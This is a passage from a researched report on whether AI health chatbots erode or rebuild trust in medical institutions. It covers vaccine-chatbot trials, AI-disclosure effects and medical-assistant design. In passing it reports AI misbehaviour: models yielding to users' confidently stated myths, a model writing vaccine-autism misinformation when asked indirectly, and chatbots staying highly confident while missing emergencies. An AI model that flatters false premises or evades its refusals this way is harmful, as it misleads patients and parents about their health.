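| Stop trusting the institution | 1% to 50% | 0.01 to 0.38 points |

The range for use runs from weekly users to everyone who uses AI for health at least occasionally, and the range for false answers comes from published tests of chatbots. Both may be too high here, because most health questions aren't about an institution's honesty. The other two ranges are guesses. Persuasion experiments inform the range for the share of people who believe a false answer, but I have found no figure on which to base the last factor.

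The share of users who receive a false answer could raise the total most, because it has the most room to rise above its middle value. The least certain factor is the share of people who believe a false answer and then stop trusting the institution. If that share is close to 1%, the effect almost disappears. With every factor at its highest value, the loss would be 7.5 points, large enough for a poll to detect but far less than the 27-point fall in trust in the CDC in Harvard's poll. The estimate leaves out people whose trust rises after an accurate answer.

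Asking more questions mainly raises the chance of receiving a false answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being false, someone who asks 12 questions a year has a 72% chance of receiving at least one false answer (1 − 0.9¹²), and the middle estimate rises from 0.15 to about 1.1 points. The real increase would probably be smaller, because errors are not independent. A chatbot that answers a vaccine question correctly in March will probably do so in April too.

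Repetition matters even more for videos because people see far more of them. If each fake video convinced one viewer in 1,000, someone who saw 200 a year would have an 18% chance of believing at least one. Again, someone unconvinced by the first 50 is probably harder to convince than average.

The cumulative effect of repeated false answers also depends on how quickly each answer's effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a political conversation with an AI remained after a month. If a false answer's effect kept shrinking at that rate, one answer a month would add up to at most about 1.7 times the effect of a single answer, and one a week to about five times. If the remaining 40% were permanent, the total would keep growing, and 12 monthly answers would have about 5.4 times the effect of one.

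### AI as an accelerant and AI as a symptom

The strongest argument that AI speeds the loss of trust is that it could drive a feedback loop. Lower trust makes people look for other explanations and resist corrections, as Nan argues, and the false claims they then accept lower their trust further. Suppose each fall in trust leads, through new false beliefs, to another fall half as large. An initial one-point fall would then grow to two points in total. AI could start such a loop by supplying large numbers of false claims, and strengthen it by answering each person's doubts individually.

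This account does not require a visible change in the polls yet. *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism* cites research suggesting that misinformation can take several years to change attitudes. The Slovak panel contains some evidence for each half of the loop, but no evidence that the loop is strong, because each effect appeared in only one of the two periods.

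The opposing view is that people turn to AI because medicine has already failed them, and their beliefs reflect that failure. The gap in belief in the autism myth is larger for social media than for AI, as one would expect if both attract people who are already doubtful. Weekly use of AI for health information rose from 13% in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, but exposure to the myths has not grown. According to KFF, the share of adults who had heard each of the four vaccine claims was fairly steady over several years, and the share who had heard that mRNA vaccines alter DNA fell from 45% in April 2025 to 36%.

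The topics sellers choose also fit this view. Malkoç notes that fake doctors concentrate on problems such as menopause, joint pain and obesity, where patients often face stigma, long waits or treatment that seems inadequate. If that is why people watch the videos, removing them would not resolve patients' dissatisfaction with their care, and they would look elsewhere for help.

The view that distrust comes first, and that belief in false claims is a symptom of it, explains the existing data better. It accounts for the strong link between people's usual levels of trust and belief, and for the similar gaps among users of different media. AI could still have a small additional effect. This view is also a less reliable guide to the future, because fake clinicians and personal chatbots have only recently become common.

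### Studies that could separate the two views

A panel study would need to begin before people started using AI for health. Researchers could recruit some of the 41% of US adults who never do so, ask them every few months how much they trust their own doctor, hospitals and the CDC, and wait for some of them to start. If AI lowers trust, new users should trust these institutions about as much as everyone else beforehand and less afterwards, with the largest drop among those who received false answers. If distrust leads people to use AI, their trust should already be low or falling before they first use it, and should not drop further afterwards. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need participants to share their chat histories and experts to check the answers.

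Long panel studies lose participants. *Longitudinal predictors of vaccine conspiracy beliefs* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,000 Japanese respondents in 2020 and had 600 by 2024. Shorter panels can survey people more often but could miss a slow loss of trust. *With time comes trust* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2025) surveyed Dutch people about COVID-19 misinformation five times in six months. Even a perfect panel might make distrust and chatbot use look like cause and effect when something else, such as a bad hospital visit, prompted both.

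Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could give half of a group of non-users free access to an AI medical assistant and regular reminders to use it, then compare the two halves' trust in medical institutions. Deliberately giving people false answers would be unethical, but this trial would measure the effect of the mix of good and bad answers the assistant normally gives.

Such a trial would have to be long. Under the middle assumptions above, if everyone in one half asked the assistant one question with a 10% chance of a false answer, trust in that half would fall by an expected 0.5 points. A trial using a yes-or-no trust question would need about 160,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If participants asked 12 questions over a year, each with an independent 10% risk, the expected fall would be about 3.6 points, and roughly 3,100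 people in each half would be enough.

The effect of exposed fakes is easier to test, because researchers don't have to make anyone believe a falsehood. They could tell a random half of participants about a deepfake of one doctor, then show everyone the same genuine video of another. They could then ask how much participants trusted the doctor in the video, their own doctor and the platform. If only trust in online videos fell, people would be drawing a sensible distinction. If trust in their own doctor fell too, the fake would have harmed a doctor who had nothing to do with it.

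## Whether AI can correct false beliefs and rebuild trust

Chatbots can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In experiments, conversations with AI have weakened conspiracy beliefs and made parents more willing to vaccinate their children. But when researchers compared chatbots with good written material, the chatbots did no better. Few trials have measured whether people trust medical institutions more after talking to a chatbot. The most encouraging result comes from China, where parents with access to a vaccine chatbot were nearly three times as likely as others to consult a health professional about the vaccine.

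### The case for repair

The argument for using chatbots to correct false beliefs is older than today's language models. A conversation with a trusted expert can change someone's mind about a vaccine, but there are too few experts to talk to everyone. According to Inserm, France's national health research institute, a French team therefore built a chatbot that answered 51 common questions about COVID-19 vaccines. After a few minutes with it, the number of participants with positive views of vaccination rose by 37%. The comparison group read only a brief paragraph, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information rather than the conversation. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, repeated the experiment with British adults who were neutral about or opposed to the vaccines, and found an improvement of similar size.

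Language models can go further, because they can answer almost any question, at any hour, in the person's own terms. That matters most where doctors are scarce. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eastern Africa averaged 0.9 general practitioners per 10,000 people between 2018 and 2022, against 12.8 in Western Europe. China has 2.77. A member of the team behind a Chinese vaccine chatbot said in a statement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that such tools "can be transformative" in under-resourced settings.

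Users gave similar reasons in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*. They liked getting answers without an appointment (21 people), plain language (20) and being able to ask follow-up questions (16). Another 19 said that a chatbot helped them decide whether to seek care. Patients who distrust their doctors often complain that they get too little time or that nobody listens, so a chatbot offers some of what they miss. But 23 respondents wrote that chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis.

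A parent who gets a patient, accurate answer about a vaccine from an AI might also think better of the pediatrician who recommended it, but nearly all the trials have tested only whether the answer changes the parent's view of the vaccine.

### Chatbots against leaflets

The strictest trial so far concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which prevents about 90% of HPV-associated cancers. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK in spring 2025. Their children were old enough for the vaccine but had not had it, or the parents weren't sure whether they had. On a scale from 0 to 100, parents rated their likelihood of having the child vaccinated within a year at 27 on average.

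About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received nothing. Another read about 600 words from their own country's health agency, which stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. The other two talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot built on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version wrote in GPT-4o's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other kept to three sentences per message.

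The effects in the table are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If that spread was about 25 points, as it was for the changes in parents' ratings, an effect of 0.53 is roughly 13 points on the 100-point scale.

| What parents received | Effect on intention straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
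| Public health materials | 0.53 | Still higher than no message | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | Still higher than no message | No clear difference |

None of the three increased the share of parents who reported, 45 days later, that their child had been vaccinated. They also did not increase clicks on a link for booking a vaccination, or willingness to vaccinate against flu or COVID-19. "Vaccination is more than a communication problem," co-author Alison Buttenheim says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). Parents may need an appointment, a pediatrician and time off work, and 45 days is a short time to arrange all that.

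The chatbots may have done slightly worse than the table suggests. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents started the session but left before rating their intention again, compared with 9 in the group that read the materials and 11 in the group that received nothing. The parents who dropped out had been a little more hesitant at the start. Sehgal and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis by estimating the missing answers from what they knew about each parent, but this cannot fully correct for parents who left because the chatbot annoyed them.

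Other features of the trial favoured the written materials. Sehgal acknowledges that, outside a trial, some hesitant parents might not choose to spend three minutes on a CDC web page. Parents in the trial chose to spend about 70 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the written materials. The researchers also recruited fewer parents than planned, so they could have missed a small lasting effect of the chatbots.

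A second trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, gave a similar result. A conversation with an AI raised parents' intention to vaccinate their daughters by 7.7 points, compared with 5.5 for a CDC brochure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI was more likely to produce very large increases, such as 30 points or more. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so a new trial needs to test it. If the new trial finds it too, chatbots might be most useful for a minority of parents whose particular worry a brochure doesn't address.

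### The trial in which more girls were vaccinated

In contrast to Sehgal's results, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* that a chatbot changed parents' behavior. Their trial ran from January to May 2024 and included 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and in urban and rural parts of Anhui province. They randomized whole school classes, 90 to each arm, because parents in the same class talk to each other. Parents in one arm could use the chatbot for two weeks, while the others got only the usual local vaccine promotion.

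By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot arm had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the comparison arm. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot arm and one in the comparison arm had received the vaccine, partly because the version most parents wanted was scarce and could take six months or more to get.

This trial succeeded where Sehgal's did not, but its chatbot had a much easier comparison to beat, since Hou and colleagues did not give the other parents a good leaflet. The chatbot also differed in that it ran on GPT-4 but drew its answers from a database that the team had built from Chinese health authorities' information and that public health experts had checked. The database covered safety, common rumours, prices, clinic locations and how to book. Parents could ask when it suited them, and the researchers sent them the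 link again every four days, which may itself have reminded them about the vaccine. The length of the conversations does not explain the different results, since parents in China typically logged in once and a typical session lasted 2.9 minutes.

The parents were also much more willing at the start. Before the trial, 74% of those in the chatbot arm were willing to vaccinate their daughters. The chatbot did not raise that share or their confidence in the vaccine compared with the other arm, so it probably worked mainly by helping willing parents act. A menu-based chatbot in Argentina, which The Communication Initiative describes, supports this explanation. It told people where and when they could get vaccinated and sent reminders, and it raised vaccination more than one-way reminders did.

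In Sehgal's HPV trial, chatbots changed parents' intentions to vaccinate but not their behaviour. Hou's trial found a change in behaviour, although willingness stayed the same. Neither trial therefore shows that a chatbot can both change a reluctant parent's mind and get the child vaccinated.

### Two longer programmes

CNRS's *Testing The Effectiveness Of Two Interventions To Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy Among Adolescents* describes a French study of 8,590 pupils in their last year of middle school, with one class per school. Some teachers received a kit of classroom activities, others received a chatbot to use in a lesson of about an hour, and a third group taught the standard curriculum. Mercier and Pasquinelli (2025), in *Combattre l’hésitation vaccinale chez les adolescents*, report small but reliable effects, with pupils who had either the kit or the chatbot knowing more about vaccines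 and viewing them more favourably than the third group.

The French chatbot gave answers that experts had written in advance to questions pupils picked from a menu, rather than using a language model. The trial is good evidence that vaccine information can improve attitudes, which some researchers had doubted, but it provides little evidence of what generative AI adds. The team lists a version with generative AI as a possible next step.

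*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a more intensive approach with 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused COVID-19 vaccines or had accepted them only because a government, school or employer required it. Half took an online course for about an hour a week over five weeks and discussed each part with a chatbot named Auricle. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people talk through their mixed feelings instead of lecturing them. The other half received weekly messages with links to government web pages on the same subjects.

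Hesitancy fell in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly over six months of follow-up. Participants who used Auricle said they were more ready to be vaccinated at the end of the course (*d* = 0.52), but this was a secondary outcome.

People have done better with the same method. In *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, trained midwives talked with new mothers in two French hospitals. Hesitancy fell by 5.8 points more on a 100-point scale among these mothers than among mothers who got a leaflet. The comparison somewhat favors the midwives, because the French trial had 733 participants and could detect smaller differences than the chatbot trial. New mothers may also be more open to advice about their baby's vaccines than adults who had refused their own.

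### Why these conversations work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why AI can change beliefs, though it studied conspiracy theories, not vaccines. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and an AI replied to those reasons. The first of two experiments used GPT-4 and changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which features mattered. Participants' belief averaged about 82 out of 100 at the start.

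| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

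Only telling the AI not to use evidence clearly weakened the effect. The AI then told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but lost most of its influence. The experiment could detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or length might still matter a little.

The second experiment, with GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is needed to lower belief. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message written in reply to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8, and a conversation about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4. After statistical adjustment, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

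These results help explain why a leaflet could match a chatbot in Sehgal's trial. The reasons people give for believing conspiracy theories vary widely, and few people know enough to answer them all. Parents' doubts about the HPV vaccine are more predictable, and a well-written leaflet can cover the common ones, such as whether the vaccine is safe and necessary. If so, AI should have the biggest advantage when someone has an unusual worry. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that a doctor who knew the right facts might do as well. But an appointment rarely leaves time to research a patient's particular theory.

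Across three experiments, belief also fell by about 11 points among people with fairly low trust in AI, though it fell further among those who trusted AI more. This matters for rebuilding trust in health agencies, because many people who distrust them may also distrust technology companies.

### Corrected beliefs, but no better judgement

Correcting one false claim does not prepare someone to judge the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, participants discussed some items with a GPT-4o-based chatbot that could search the web and tried to change their minds when they were wrong, and then judged new items alone.

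Participants were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. The researchers think people came to depend on the chatbot and put less effort into their own judgements.

This is a small study, and each participant judged only four new items per session. The researchers compared people with their own earlier scores, so boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline. The lack of improvement is therefore better supported than the decline. The fakes were AI-generated news items, and someone can be poor at spotting those but good at judging a claim about vaccines.

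In Hou and colleagues' study, parents given a chatbot got better at telling rumours about HPV from facts. Their score rose from 2.5 to 2.7 out of 4, while the other parents stayed at 2.4. But the chatbot's database included rebuttals of common vaccine rumours, so these parents may have learned facts about one vaccine without learning how to judge unfamiliar claims. Someone who relies on a chatbot for each new claim also needs it to be right each time. Rani and colleagues removed the six news items that their system had misjudged, so the system was right about every item that remained.

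### What happens to trust and care-seeking

A parent can accept that the HPV vaccine is safe and still think the agency recommending it hides other things, so researchers would have to measure trust separately from beliefs about the vaccine. Most have not. Sehgal and colleagues asked parents about their trust in public health institutions at the start of the trial but did not list it among the outcomes measured afterwards.

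The Hong Kong trial is an exception. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted the government to provide the best possible information about COVID-19 vaccines. After five weeks, those who had used the assistant gave higher ratings than those who had received links (*d* = 0.54), a medium-sized effect that is larger than most of those in the vaccine trials.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the trial's findings. One of the course's five parts covered the Hong Kong government's own efforts, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of presenting the government's case directly. The researchers also removed what they call the top 30% of outliers, an unusual step that could affect the result, although they report that a second analysis supported their findings. Finally, the trial measured trust in a government's vaccine information,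 which is not the same as trust in doctors or hospitals.

Whether people seek care shows what they do, rather than how they rate an institution. In Hou's trial, 49.1% of parents who had the chatbot consulted a health professional about the HPV vaccine within two weeks, compared with 17.6% of the others. Parents do not usually seek advice they think is worthless, so the chatbot at least did not drive them away from professionals. But some may have gone because the chatbot left them unsure. There were also about seven consultations for every girl who was vaccinated or booked, and clinics would have to handle that extra work if a whole province used the chatbot.

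A trial of P&P Care, a Chinese primary care chatbot, enrolled 2,113 participants in 11 provinces but did not measure trust. Researchers designed the chatbot with patients, caregivers and community health workers, who asked for a voice option and short videos explaining how to start and end a consultation. All participants used the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, and half watched the videos first. Those who watched them scored higher on awareness of their own health needs (2.95 against 2.34 out of 5), but both groups scored below the target of 3.5 that the researchers had set during development.

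The trial had no ordinary-care group because doctors were too scarce and were reluctant to let researchers record their consultations. It can therefore show that the videos helped people use the chatbot, but not that the chatbot was better than a doctor or changed trust in doctors. The team also reports that none of the chatbot's answers was unsafe or invented over thousands of exchanges. Other chatbots have often made errors, so this result may reflect how the team checked the answers as well as how good they were.

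### Back to the clinic, or away from it

Participants' opinions of P&P Care suggest that it could either replace doctor visits or support them. About four in five considered it more useful than their current primary care. Of these, about 68% valued its preliminary diagnoses, and half valued its help in communicating with their doctor. Participants who had watched the videos rated the chatbot's report 4.18 out of 5 for making it easier to talk to a physician.

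Patients who already have a doctor seem to use chatbots mostly alongside that doctor's care. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewees judged chatbot answers against their physician's explanations, trusting the chatbot more when the two agreed and less when they conflicted. The researchers warn against concluding that chatbot use strengthens the patient-doctor relationship, since they recorded only what patients described. People with a serious diagnosis also have little choice but to see a doctor.

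A survey by Ding and Wang suggests that Chinese adults who have asked AI about their symptoms trust physicians only slightly more than AI chatbots for health information. On a scale from 1 to 5, physicians scored 3.82 for trust, government health agencies 3.80, AI chatbots 3.66, search engines 3.26 and social media 3.11. The survey left out people who had given up on doctors, who would probably rank chatbots higher.

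Those people are the hardest to study and the most important for determining whether chatbots replace medical visits. In KFF's March poll, 42% of Americans who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. Some did not need to, and some could not afford it, so the figure does not measure how many visits chatbots replaced. A trial would have to compare visits among people with and without access to a chatbot, and record whether the missed visits mattered.

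A chatbot's design probably has much to do with whether its users go on to see a professional. Hou's chatbot covered one vaccine and gave the addresses of clinics. Users still needed a clinic to get vaccinated, so contacting one was the natural next step. A general chatbot that explains a rash, suggests a cream and answers every follow-up question gives the user less reason to see a professional. Sehgal's team now wants to test chatbots that book appointments, send reminders and communicate with clinicians, which would make contact with a clinic part of the service.

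### Whether the restored trust would be warranted

Whether a chatbot should restore trust in an institution depends on how reliable the institution is. Hou's team took its information from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Health Commission, whose conclusions about the HPV vaccine's safety largely match those of outside experts, so more reliance on official advice was warranted. But the same design would spread an agency's errors just as efficiently. A chatbot that drew only on the US CDC's current pages about vaccines and autism could lead a parent away from the evidence while making the agency seem helpful.

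Higher trust in the government, which the Hong Kong trial counted as a success, is a good outcome only if the government's vaccine information was accurate. The researchers did not test that, and a similar chatbot could raise trust in an unreliable government. A safer aim for a chatbot is to get the claim right, explain which bodies agree and which do not, and let people decide how much to trust them. Some people would then trust an agency less, sometimes with good reason.

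Telling people a chatbot's purpose does not seem to make it much less persuasive. In the conspiracy experiment, telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect by less than two points, a difference that could be due to chance. A health agency could therefore say openly that its chatbot is there to encourage vaccination, which would give people a fair chance to be sceptical.

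People can also trust a chatbot too much. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a November experiment on people who look up health information with language models, found that explaining the models' risks lowered trust on every measure. People thought the models less competent and less honest, and were less willing to follow their advice or share personal information. This is an improvement if people trusted the models too much before. But warranted trust also means believing a chatbot more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a general fall in trust would make people doubt good answers as well as bad ones.

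### When an institution's own message comes from AI

Agencies and hospitals can also use AI to write leaflets, letters and social media posts, but evidence suggests that disclosing this lowers trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI, mainly because they saw the use of AI as less legitimate. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and trust fell whether or not people had already suspected AI use, though it fell less among those with a positive view of AI.

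Readers can react to an AI label even if they like the text, as Sun and colleagues found with health information. In a study that *LLM or Human?* cites, participants rated the quality of labelled and unlabelled text about the same but thought authors who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. This could be the more damaging result for a health agency, whose influence depends on people believing that experts stand behind its advice.

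News organisations are a closer parallel, because they too ask the public to rely on information it cannot check. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes experiments in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, regardless of whether the headlines were true or who had written them. The labels also lowered people's opinion of the outlets, and the effect was larger for political news than for entertainment. Americans now see the CDC in partisan terms, so an AI label might reduce trust in it more than in a hospital, but that is an extrapolation from news.

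An agency that did not disclose its use of AI would probably not be found out from the text alone. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, found little evidence that people could tell AI-written health advice from advice written by a person. Neither training nor experience of the illness helped. But participants wanted organisations to disclose AI use, and the strength of that wish was closely related to trust. Silence would avoid the penalty for disclosure only until a journalist or employee revealed the practice, and the agency would then have to explain why it had kept quiet.

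The wording of the label may matter. In one of the headline experiments, readers appeared to take "AI-generated" to mean that no person had supervised the content. If so, an agency could lose less trust by naming the doctor who checked a leaflet and describing what the AI did. Chatbots make mistakes about health, so readers have good reason to discount a leaflet that nobody checked, but much less reason if a qualified person has gone through every line.

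## How a medical assistant should be designed

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models that could give the right answer often failed to convey it to users. A medical assistant therefore needs safeguards throughout the conversation as well as medical knowledge. Suppose a parent writes: "My 13-month-old had the MMR vaccine nine days ago. Now he has a fever and a rash and he won't look at me. This is the autism starting, isn't it?"

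A mild fever and rash about a week after this vaccine are common and usually harmless. But a feverish child who doesn't respond normally may be seriously ill, and a rash that doesn't fade when pressed can be a sign of meningitis. The parent may be mistaking an emergency for autism, so an assistant could answer the vaccine question accurately while the child got worse.

### Looking for an emergency first

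The assistant should check for danger signs first. Nurses who take calls from patients do this with written guidelines, and in *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa et al., 2026), a model follows the same guidelines. The model reads a nurse's note, picks one of 314 guidelines and answers its yes-or-no questions, which are ordered from signs that need an ambulance down to care at home. A fixed rule, rather than the model, then sets the level of urgency by taking the most urgent question with a "yes" and giving the advice attached to it. A nurse can see which question determined the advice.

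The system, using GPT-5.2, gave the right advice in 95% of 566 written cases. GPT-5.2 alone was right in 47% of cases and recommended more urgency than necessary in 44%. On a subset of 50 cases, the system was right 98% of the time and a panel of five nurses was right 94.4% of the time.

The test favoured the system because the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the cases and built each one around a single guideline question. The system treats any symptom missing from the note as absent. That may be safe when the note is by a nurse who has already asked the important questions. But the parent's message doesn't mention whether the rash fades under pressure, and treating that omission as a "no" would be dangerous.

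### Asking for the missing facts

For messages from the public, a safer rule is to record each danger sign as present, absent or unknown, then ask about any unknown sign that would change the advice. The assistant could ask this parent, "Does he respond when you touch him and speak to him? Does the rash fade when you press a glass against it?" It should put the emergency instruction in the same message, since the parent might not reply. If the parent can't tell, the assistant should assume the danger sign is present.

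There is better evidence that people need a medical chatbot to ask them questions than that chatbots ask good ones. People in Bean's trial often left out important facts, and most of the prose answers in Fraile Navarro's study contained no questions for the patient.

A chatbot can also ask several questions and still miss the important one. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) scored two patient triage tools on accuracy, whether they asked enough, how clearly they communicated and how well they summarised the case for the clinician. This revealed trade-offs that a single score would have hidden. Both tools had limited success recognising thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare and dangerous clotting disorder, perhaps because a tool is unlikely to ask about a disease it hasn't considered. The lay raters were young, healthy graduate students, so the results may not apply to older or sicker users.

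Developers should also measure how far off each wrong answer is, because a model that is often slightly wrong may be safer than one that is rarely but badly wrong. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models that had to ask questions to gather information before judging urgency, and their ranking changed depending on whether the researchers counted all cases of under-triage or only the larger ones.

### Choosing the sources

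Grounding a model's answers in medical sources helps most when the model knows little. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that searches skin disease guidelines, a textbook and case reports. On exam questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but GPT-5's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On recent cases that the models could not have seen in training, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5's from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated the material it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the total.

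The researchers then asked 46 physicians to answer questions alone and again after seeing CORA's answer and sources. The team registered this part of the study in June 2026 and ran CORA on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The results depended largely on whether they thought a cited passage supported CORA's answer.

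| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The last row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A passage about the right disease can still fail to support the answer, and patients would probably find that harder to spot than physicians did. An assistant should therefore quote the sentence it relies on, and an automatic check should confirm that the sentence supports the claim.

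Vetted sources can also be wrong, out of date or inconsistent. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found 16 cases in which two passages from the assistant's approved library gave conflicting advice. One source recommends repeating emergency contraception if the woman vomits within three hours, while the World Health Organization (WHO) sets the limit at two hours. Two WHO documents also differ on whether active labour starts at 4 or 5 centimetres of dilatation. A model that receives two conflicting passages may follow either one and cite it correctly.

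The assistant should also decline to answer when its library doesn't cover the question, but this is hard to automate. *MAM-AI* tested several signals, including how well the retrieved passages matched the question, and none could separate questions the library could answer from those it couldn't. *ARCagent* (2026) reports more success in a demonstration where a system declined to give a numerical threshold because none of its passages contained one, but a few selected examples can't establish how often it would do so.

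Without a fixed list of sources, a chatbot can choose its sources haphazardly. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) lists 41 organisations that ChatGPT cited 53 times in total in health answers. Most were medical societies or patient charities, but one was a plastic surgery site in Utrecht. Answers also vary with who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a study of mental health questions, models' answers mentioned the FDA 30% of the time for clinicians but only 14% of the time for people asking for themselves.

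Developers could rank sources separately for each kind of question. The current drug label should come first for questions about doses, and reviews of all the relevant studies should come first for questions about whether something causes a disease. A single ranking of institutions would give an agency the same authority on every subject, including those where its advice may be poor.

### Correcting the premise

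The parent's message combines a question with a false assumption. The assistant should check the assumption separately against its sources, then answer the question as if it had been asked neutrally. The parent may be partly right, because the vaccine could have caused the fever and the rash. An assistant that had learned only to contradict vaccine worries might deny that too, and lose the parent's trust when the pediatrician confirmed it.

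Tests with neutral questions probably overstate how well chatbots correct myths. In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, an expert panel gave ChatGPT moderate scores for correcting misinformation. The researchers say these scores may be an upper limit, because hesitant people tend to state their beliefs as facts and models often agree with confident users. Developers could test for this by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once assuming the myth is true, and counting how often the medical content of the answer changes. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to use only true claims helps, but a model can still mislead by leaving things out.

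A medical assistant should refuse to write an article that presents as fact the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, however the person words the request. Gemini 3.0 Pro refused direct requests in November 2025 but complied with nearly all the indirect ones, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases is not enough. The assistant could instead check whether a stranger who found its draft online would believe the false claim. A teacher could still get an example of a myth with its correction attached. But users can delete the correction, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can remove the check.

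### Telling people how sure to be

Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. The line is true, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right. If all 100 carry the same warning, a reader can only conclude that each has a 90% chance of being right. Now suppose the assistant shows a warning on only 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. Of the 85 answers without a warning, 81 are right, or about 95%. Of the 15 with a warning, 9 are right, or 60%. The assistant makes the same number of mistakes, but readers can tell which answers most need checking.

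This only works if the assistant has some sign that it may be wrong, and its stated confidence is often no help. In the psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency. There is some evidence that newer models do better. In *ELICITED*, published in August 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency. Until such signals are reliable, developers could attach warnings to the types of question that chatbots are known to answer badly.

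#### An experiment with stronger warnings

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better. The researchers randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard line. The other four also read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer, and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and two of the four groups also learned how the models' design leads to those risks. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations, with answers that GPT-5.2 had written in January 2026, and rated their trust in chatbots and their confidence in deciding when to use them for health.

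| Comparison | Trust (1 to 5) | Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards against the standard line | 2.73 against 3.13 | 3.85 against 3.97, could be chance |
| Health risks against general risks | Lower with health risks (*d* = −0.26) | No clear difference |
| Explaining how models work against not explaining | Slightly lower (*d* = −0.21), could be chance | No clear difference |

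The cards lowered trust but didn't make people feel more able to decide when to rely on a chatbot. Many wrote afterwards that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among the people who knew least, and raised confidence only among those who knew more. That comparison was exploratory, and the researchers measured knowledge with just two questions.

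The experiment measured how confident people felt, not whether they relied on the right answers. Participants who saw the cards saw them only once. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard line has an effect.

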